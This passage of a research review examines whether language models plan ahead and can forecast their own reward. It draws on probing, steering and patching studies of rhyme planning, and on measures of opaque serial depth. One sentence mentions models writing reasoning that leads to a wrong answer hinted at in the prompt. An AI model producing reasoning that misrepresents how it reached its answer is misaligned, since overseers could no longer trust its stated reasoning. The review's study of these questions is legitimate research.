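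Response length has only a moderate effect on the scores of recent reward models. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic data set for training chat models, reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. A linear prediction from length therefore explains about 10% of the variance in scores. The longest response received the highest reward for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.37 and 0.27 for two reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

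These figures assume the length is known exactly. If a probe's forecast correlates at 0.8 with the actual length, and its errors are unrelated to the score, the correlation with reward falls from 0.31 to 0.25, and the share of variance explained falls from about 10% to 6%.

The correlations also mix two effects because they are computed over all responses at once. A reward model may give a higher score to the longer of two responses to the same prompt, or it may give higher scores on prompts that call for long responses. If every response has the typical length for its prompt, only the second effect helps predict differences in V(x).

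*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) varied length directly by having two models give concise, default and detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose with it. The scores came from a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain, and a longer response has more chances to cover them.

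*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people may also have good reasons to prefer longer responses, since these often contain more explanation and evidence. Whether the rater's preference is a bias or a sound judgement makes no difference to forecasting the reward.

There seem to be no comparable figures for refusals or for a response's stance, so Hasanaliyev and colleagues' suggestion about low scores for refusals remains speculative.

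### Does the prompt settle the attribute?

With greedy decoding, the prompt determines both the activations at its end and every attribute of the response, so we should expect the two to be related. A probe may succeed because it detects something in the prompt that correlates with the attribute.

One of the multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy would go if he wanted to be where the people were, and one of the options is "populated areas". Anyone who reads the question can guess which option the model will choose. A probe could make the same guess from a representation of the question's meaning, even if the model had not yet represented its own answer. It could predict response length in the same way, since a question about the importance of oceans usually gets a longer response than a request for a date.

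A probe that transfers between data sets may still be reading simple properties of the prompt. In both GSM8K and MATH, a problem that mentions many quantities is likely to need many steps, so a probe that counted quantities would transfer. Dong and colleagues also argue that the attributes emerge gradually over the layers, which they take as evidence of learned computation. But a model needs several layers to work out what a question means, whether or not it plans an answer.

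A prompt-only baseline predicts the same attribute from the prompt's words, or from another network's embedding of the prompt, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues did for expected reward. It would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the prompt's wording and meaning. If this baseline forecast the animal as well as the probe did, the probe's success would not be evidence that the model had chosen one. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and, for length, with the models' own estimates, but not with such a baseline. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, a baseline using the words of the problem achieved much of the activation probe's performance.

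Another control is to sample several responses to the same prompt. If a model had settled on a parrot before writing, nearly every sample would contain one, even if the samples began differently. If the animals varied, the activations could show only how likely each one was. The most informative prompts would leave the choice open, so that different models settle on different animals. Dong and colleagues used one greedy response per prompt and suggest that future work average over about ten samples or predict the whole distribution.

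Neither control would show that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers would have to change the activations and check whether the response changes accordingly. If replacing the representation of a parrot with that of an owl made the model write a sentence that leads up to an owl, the representation would be part of a plan. Dong and colleagues did not change the activations, though other researchers have since steered models towards different planned words.

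The study has none of the three controls, so it shows that the attributes are predictable but not that the model plans them. This matters little to someone who only wants to forecast a score, because a signal that correlates with the response's length is as useful as one that represents a planned length.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Activations can predict later text even in a model that never prepares for it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful at later positions, even if they don't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and those features happen to be useful later too. For example, a letter's formal tone helps predict both its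 next word and its closing phrase.

Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. The loss is a sum of prediction errors, one for each position. Each position reads the activations of earlier positions, so the error at position j also depends on the computation at every earlier position i. Write θᵢ for the weights as used at position i and ℓⱼ for the error at position j. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is then

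Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next token, while those with j > i push the computation at position i to be useful later. Wu and colleagues remove the terms with j > i and call the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to help later positions. The myopia gap, which is the increase in loss compared with normal training, measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

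The first test of the method used an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. The model receives a random number xₙ at each position. With probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must repeat xₙ. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. Normally trained models did this, unlike myopically trained ones. At p = 0.3, the loss was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Normal training still produced pre-caching at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed.

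Multiplication gave a similar result. A normally trained model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, and a myopic one 26% of the time. When Wu and colleagues padded pairs of five-digit numbers with extra zeros, the normal model became more accurate, probably because it used the extra positions for intermediate calculations. The same padding lowered the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%.

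The gap was small for ordinary text. The table shows the average prediction error (cross-entropy) of models with the architecture of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of this benefit. Its loss is 0.12 higher than the normal model's, which means that the normal model gives the correct next token about 13% more probability on average. So at this scale, most of the useful information in earlier activations consists of breadcrumbs.

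Wu and colleagues also tested models from the Pythia family with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. They started from normally trained checkpoints, so part of the gap may reflect how much myopic training disrupted existing features. The largest model is also small by current standards, and all of the training texts were 64 tokens long, much shorter than a typical chat response.

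### Which features predict later tokens

Pre-caching can also be essential in very small models. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is about six times the one for GPT-2, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on pre-caching. Grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, developed almost equally well under both kinds of training. Pre-caching contributed to a feature that tracks how far into the story the text is, and such a feature could help forecast how much of the story remains.

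Rofin and colleagues also point out a third way for features with no immediate use to arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps with the next token at some positions, the model may compute it at others where it doesn't. A feature that a probe finds at the end of the prompt may be a by-product of this sharing.

Retraining a large model to separate these causes would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, they used an approximation. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, supplied the features. Rofin and colleagues deleted one feature at a time at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

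Q = total change in the predictions for later tokens / change in the prediction for the next token

If deleting a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later ones by a total of 0.06, then Q = 3. A high Q suggests pre-caching, and a low Q suggests the feature mainly helps predict the next token. Features with very high or very low Q were more often related to code and other formal text.

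Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the same activations, and checked which features the maps relied on. If models looked ahead by pre-caching, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q, but the correlation between Q and reliance was negative at every distance, so features for the next token contributed more to predicting later ones. They regard this as strong evidence that lookahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

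The result is strong for a linear prediction of nearby tokens, but the test would miss some kinds of preparation. A model reading code may store a variable's type for later use. That feature affects later predictions only once the variable appears again, and on its own it is little help in predicting the token five positions later. The test also did not cover attributes of a whole response, such as its length or final answer.

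### How far ahead the activations reach

The amount of lookahead depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on different tasks and measured how much information the activations over the prompt share with the activations that determine each later token. They avoided probes, because a powerful probe can solve part of the task itself. Instead, they trained a network to compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, and computed the mutual information between codes, which is

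I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. Mutual information is zero if one code says nothing about the other. If there are two equally common codes and they always match, it is one bit. The compression discards detail, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only relative values.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In another task, the model received a list of connections between numbered nodes and had to find a path from node 1 to node 2. The shared information stayed high for later nodes in the path. On paths of four nodes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

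Shared information has the same weakness as a successful probe, because the list of connections largely determines the later nodes. A second experiment handles this better. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that didn't lead to the goal, and the three paths shared no intermediate nodes. Using only the cases a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information its activations contained about the correct path it did not write, and divided this by the information about the decoy. The prompt lists the connections of both paths, so a model that only stored the prompt would have a ratio near 1.

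| Path length | Training | Unused correct path / decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

On short paths, the models had clearly distinguished correct paths from the decoy before writing anything. The evidence is weaker on long paths, especially for next-token training. If the decoy also starts at node 1, a random first step is right two thirds of the time, so an accuracy of 60% doesn't require lookahead.

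V(x) is an average over responses, so information about several possible continuations is also better for estimating it than a commitment to one would be.

### Training on more of the future

The rows for several tokens refer to multi-token prediction, in which extra output layers use the same activations to predict tokens beyond the next one. Developers have used it for large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect on lookahead, even though it explicitly trains activations to contain information about later text. It helped on long paths, slightly hurt on short ones, and made little difference to the grammar task.

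Training a model to predict a few tokens ahead may not teach it to look far enough ahead. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a task in which two separate paths lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step requires lookahead, because in training the model always sees the correct path so far and can find each later node by looking up what the previous one connects to. Models trained on next-token prediction fitted the training graphs perfectly but generalised poorly to new ones. Models trained on multi-token prediction did worse as the paths got longer, and even with four extra output layers they couldn't solve paths of eight nodes.

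Mahajan and colleagues instead train one extra output layer to predict a summary of the text to come. The simplest summary lists which tokens will appear, without their order. With this layer added in training, the models solved every new graph at both path lengths tested. The extra layer is not used when the model writes its answer, so the improvement must come from the shared layers, whose activations have to contain enough information about the path to get the first step right.

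Many later tokens are impossible to predict, so for natural text Mahajan and colleagues train the extra layer to predict a learned summary of them instead of a full list. The summary consists of the activations of a second language model, which is trained to read text from right to left. The table shows results in per cent for models with 8 billion parameters. The multi-token models had one extra output layer. On the mathematics and coding tests, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

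| Test | Next token | Several tokens | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The learned summary beats next-token training on five of the six tests, although its lead on MATH is within the margin of error. At 3 billion parameters, a variant of multi-token prediction from DeepSeek did better than the learned summary on most tests. Training the right-to-left model roughly doubles the compute required, and Mahajan and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute. Training a normal model for longer might therefore produce some of the same gain.

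## Causal tests of whether models plan words ahead

Dong and colleagues predicted from the prompt's activations which animal a model would bring into a story, but they did not test whether those activations influenced the choice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They first repeated the probing with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models from the original study, and got similar accuracy. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other. If the activations had determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. In Llama and five Qwen-3 models, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal stayed in more than 70%.

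The information the probe found at the last token had little effect on the story. However, the swap would not have removed a choice stored at earlier tokens, because the model could still attend to the rest of its own prompt.

An intervention is stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe, which may only reflect a correlation. If researchers change a representation but not the text, and the continuation changes in the way they predicted, the representation can affect what the model writes.

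### Planning forward and backward in one couplet

Most of these experiments use rhyming couplets, because the first line determines what sound the second should end on. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

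A model could improvise such a line by writing about hunger and choosing a rhyme only at the last word. Or it could represent "rabbit" before it starts the line. In forward planning, this early representation causes the line to end in "rabbit". In backward planning, it also influences the preceding words, such as "like a starving", so that "rabbit" fits.

Hanna and Ameisen require both before they call something latent planning. Their example of forward planning alone is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and need this representation to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't shape the word in between.

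### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or word. They found that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise.

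When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line in "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model built a different sentence that ended in "green". The same intervention had an effect only at the newline token. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons.

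Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to its last word. One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

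Injection alone is weak evidence that a model normally plans, because a strong enough push towards "green" might affect a model that never plans. Suppression is more convincing because it removes something the model had computed itself.

It is less clear how often Haiku plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their network may have had no feature for the planned word. They also warn that the cases they present are successes, and that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

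### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, because the weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To turn rhymes in "-ing" into rhymes in "-ight", they added this vector to the activations:

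1.5 × (mean activation over "-ight" lines − mean activation over "-ing" lines)

They added it at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and in whichever layer worked best. They computed the means from 85 lines per family and tested the vectors on the other 20, with 50 completions each.

Steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering, except for the models that were worst at rhyming. Other words in the line changed too. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

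Different wording doesn't prove backward planning, because the new words may not make the new rhyme any more likely. To test this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. For instance, a model might complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" again, even though it can no longer see the "brick" in the first line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as normal lines led to their original one.

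The topic of the poem could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness. The second line is then likely to be about darkness too, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model has not planned a rhyme. The steering vectors may also contain some information about topic, since they come from lines that end in such words.

In a test without rhymes, Maar and colleagues used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". When they steered a model towards "heart" at the end of a question about eyes, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often, before writing any noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

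The steering might have changed only the small word, which then led the model to a matching answer. Maar and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B. One question asked how many of 7 keys remained after 4 were lost, and the answer began with "Now there". When steered towards the answer 1, the model wrote "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and answered 1 in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the text themselves, the model never answered 1. The steering must therefore have affected the number directly in this example, but across all questions with the answer 3, it produced a 1 in only 9% of cases.

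### Choosing "a" or "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a model to look only one word ahead, which makes it a good test of at what model size planning appears. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. The 4B and 8B models chose "an" correctly some of the time, and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

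Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. On examples where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not. None of these changes had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models choose by default.

Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features again but kept all the other features fixed, to check whether the effect arose only because the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly in the direction of "an". The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features, including some that represent the choice of article.

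When the small models were told how many dogs there were and how many had left, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Given the right verb, every model always named the right number. The small models could therefore work out the number, but did not use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

Success on one of these tasks doesn't carry over to all the others. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few features for the planned noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks, depending on how common and important each task is in training, rather than learning one general mechanism.

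### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models planned less well over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. In the larger models, this looked mostly like late retrieval. Towards the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line end became active, and the models then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

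Researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which the researchers define as forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had adapted the steered line to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line than when completing the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both, so they found no strong backward planning, although the results for the larger models leaned slightly in that direction.

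### Where a rhyme can be read and where it is used

A model doesn't need to store a planned rhyme if it can attend to the end of the first line while it writes. This makes steering at the last word of that line hard to interpret. Such steering resembles replacing the word, so even a model that improvised would find a different sound there and rhyme with it. An effect at the newline is better evidence of planning, because the newline has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues could steer all of their models at the last word, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the newline.

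In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, for example from 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, a probe trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

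To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token, in all layers, from one prompt to the other. The table shows what percentage of 100 completions then rhymed with the word in the prompt the activations came from.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
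|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the rhyme information at the newline. In the other large models, a probe could decode the rhyme there, but the models took it from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish places where a rhyme is decodable from causally active planning sites, where changing the rhyme information changes the poem. Llama 3 70B has no such site at the newline, so size alone doesn't produce one.

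They also copied activations one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B. The last word determined the rhyme up to about layer 30. After that the newline did, and its effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, carried nearly all of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Replacing just their outputs produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions.

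However, Gemma 3 27B can rhyme using either the newline or the last word. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to just one of them, the model still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both.

### Why the studies disagree about backward planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set the strictest criteria, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that strongly favours a specific later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and must remove the later token from the text. They gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers conclude that the model improvised.

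| Study | Models | Evidence of backward planning in couplets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing the planned word changes the line that leads to it | Yes, in selected poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | The second line alone brings back the rhyme more often than chance | Yes, in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does | Little or none |
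| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One feature for a later word affects the next word, the words between and the later word | No |

Differences between models can't explain all of this, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models. But their regeneration test can detect a much smaller effect than Hanna and Ameisen's test can. Suppose a line written to lead to an "-ight" rhyme raises the chance of that ending from 5% to 15% when the line is the model's only context. That increase counts as backward planning in the regeneration test. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line is still in the context and the steering still favours the new rhyme. If the steering produces that rhyme 40% of the time whatever the line says, the small advantage of a suitable line could disappear.

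Hanna and Ameisen made another comparison that could show such an advantage. They had the models complete both the steered line and the original line without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases with the steered line and nearly 100% with the original. The second figure was almost bound to be high, because the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed, and greedy decoding from the same text gives the same word again.

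The results are therefore compatible if open models adapt their lines to a rhyme only slightly. For example, Qwen-3 14B wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death", which could just as well have ended in "night".

The criteria of Nainani and colleagues would also miss a model that plans a sound without choosing a word, as open models may well do. When Maar and colleagues steered towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme family worked better. Haiku, by contrast, had features for particular words.

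Gemma 2 2B did meet the strict criteria on some programming tasks. In one, it had to write Python code to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify that index eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next.

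Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, and the supposed plan for a "2" in the formula was a feature in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. If "find" came before "tetrahedral", as it normally would, the model had no information yet about which formula it needed. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted how the model processed the task without removing any plan.

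Maar and colleagues found that steering shifts the choice between "a" and "an" even in models with 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found that models choose the article reliably only from 14 billion. Both findings can be true, because a representation of the noun can influence the article in smaller models without being strong enough to overcome their bias toward "a".

### How far the plans reach

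In the carrot couplet, only six tokens separate the newline from the rhyme, and the average in Ma and Rui's couplets was eight. The plan concerns one word, concept or sound, and the poem's form roughly determines where it has to go.

Planning was harder to produce in prose. Hanna and Ameisen took features that favoured a specific rhyme word shortly before it appeared, and boosted them while the models continued simple children's stories. The model might then write that a character "had a recurring dream", where the earlier words lead up to "dream". But even for the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

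More capable models may plan further ahead. Both forward and backward planning improved with size in Qwen-3, and Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in larger and instruction-tuned models. None of the models in these studies is close to today's strongest. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, though these studies did not test this. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from what it wrote.

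Unlike a plan for an upcoming word, a plan for a whole response, such as a mathematical proof, might contain the main steps, their order and a conclusion hundreds of tokens away. To find such a plan, researchers would have to change the model's representation of one step at the end of the prompt and check whether the model reorganised the rest of the proof to fit. The nearest evidence that Maar and colleagues mention comes from experiments in which a prompt hints at a wrong answer and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. In those experiments the prompt supplies the goal, so the model doesn't need to work out where its response should end.

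A planned word is also not an estimate of reward, since a rater might give the same score to a couplet that ended in "habit". But a plan can contain information about the score. In the 4B and 8B Qwen-3 models, many more features for the planned noun were active when the model went on to choose "an" correctly than when it failed. A probe could use this difference to predict success, even though the features represent the noun, such as "accountant", and not success itself.

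To test whether a model's estimate of reward depends on its plan, researchers could inject a word that ruins the rhyme, as "green" did after "light", and check whether a probe for expected reward gives a lower value before the model writes the line. None of these studies measured both planned words and expected reward.

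## How much lookahead a reward estimate needs

In the couplet experiments, the model planned a rhyme about eight tokens ahead, whereas a rater may score a response of several hundred tokens. Whether this difference matters depends on how a model estimates the reward. Some methods require it to work out the response in advance, while others need little more than the prompt's topic.

### Three routes to an estimate

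Suppose a user asks a chat model whether to pay off a loan early or invest the money. The model could recognize this as a personal finance question and estimate its reward from the score its answers to such questions usually get, about 6 out of 10. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' predictor works roughly like this, since it computes a weighted sum of features of the prompt.

The model could also form a rough plan of its response and estimate the reward from that. The plan needs to include only a few properties, such as length, stance and approach. For example, the model might represent that it will probably write 300 words, describe both options and recommend neither. If the rater dislikes evasive answers, the model would lower its estimate.

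The most demanding route is simulation, in which the model works out the response internally, word by word, and then rates it.

These routes differ in how much serial computation they need, meaning steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Recognising more kinds of prompt takes more features, but the model can compute them in parallel. A coarse plan adds a few serial steps because, for example, the length of the response can depend on the approach. In a simulation, each word can depend on all the words before it, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the response. Rating the simulated response takes further steps.

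### Fixed depth for reading, repeated depth for writing

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't finish it while reading the prompt unless it uses a shortcut.

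Writing a response removes this limit, because each new token is fed back in and passes through all the layers again. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so over a 500-token response a single chain of computation can pass through up to 16,000 layers. But only the chosen token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, so the model has to write the intermediate results of a long calculation into the text.

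Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how much serial computation fits between one written token and the next. They break the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding four numbers counts as two operations, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, the upper bound is

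11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 operations, and at the maximum length the bound is 11,662. Each layer uses many of these operations, so we can't infer from the bound how many steps of reasoning fit into one pass.

Complexity theory gives a more general limit. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't, without writing intermediate steps, decide whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that with enough of these steps, transformers can solve this problem and much harder ones. But these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show that a given model fails on a given prompt. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm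 of the input length to solve the connection problem.

### A 20-step problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If mistakes are independent and the model never corrects one, its chance of success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The model can compute this from the number of steps and its usual accuracy per step, without working out any of the 20 intermediate results. Dong and colleagues' probes could predict the number of steps from the prompt, and the model could learn its usual accuracy from experience with similar problems.

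The step count doesn't have to be exact. An estimate of 15 steps gives a success rate of 74%, and one of 25 steps gives 60%. Small errors in the estimated accuracy per step matter more, since an accuracy of 97% would give a success rate of 54% and one of 99% would give 82%. The formula is also less useful when a model checks its work and recovers from mistakes, which may be one reason success was sometimes harder to predict for models that reasoned at length.

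Simulating a single response gives a worse estimate of V(x) than a rough count of the steps. The simulated response either succeeds or fails, so the estimate is either 1 or 0, and its average squared error is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22. Guessing 15 steps instead of 20 gives a squared error of about 0.005. The model would have to average about 44 independent simulations to do as well.

Predicting whether one particular response is right can be much harder. At temperature 0, a perfect forecast is possible in principle. But if the model answers 100 different 20-step problems at that temperature and gets 67 right, predicting 0.67 for every problem gives an R² of zero. To do better, a predictor has to tell which problems the model will get wrong. Some of those 33 may show visible signs of difficulty, such as unusually large numbers. For the rest, the predictor may have no faster method than doing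 the calculation and looking for the mistake.

### How many steps models can plan without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps models can learn to carry out before writing their first token. The task resembles the one Mahajan and colleagues used, except that the model has to name only the first node on the correct branch. Two or more branches of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between randomly numbered nodes, along with the central node and the last node on the correct branch.

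For example, suppose the centre is 5, the branches are 5–8–2–9 and 5–1–7–4, and the target is 4. The model can trace the path backwards from 4 to 7 to 1, and answer 1. Simple cues don't help, because nodes 8 and 1 look alike until the model connects one of them to the target.

Xu and colleagues define the number of latent steps as the number of connections between the centre and the target, which is three in this example. The model needs to look up only two of them, because the answer is one connection away from the centre. They leave out branches of length two, where the answer is the target's neighbour.

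Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, with no help on the intermediate nodes. A model passed at a given depth if it clearly beat random guessing for at least one of five branch counts, ranging from 2 to 10.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
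| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it had to answer directly. OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for this model, so the figure of seven may understate what it could learn.

The models could carry out more steps than they could learn from direct training. After training on five-step graphs, the best ones beat chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although training directly on six-step graphs had failed. (The detailed results say GPT-4o beat chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine steps rather than eight.) When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path backwards, the models solved 20-step graphs after 20 training updates.

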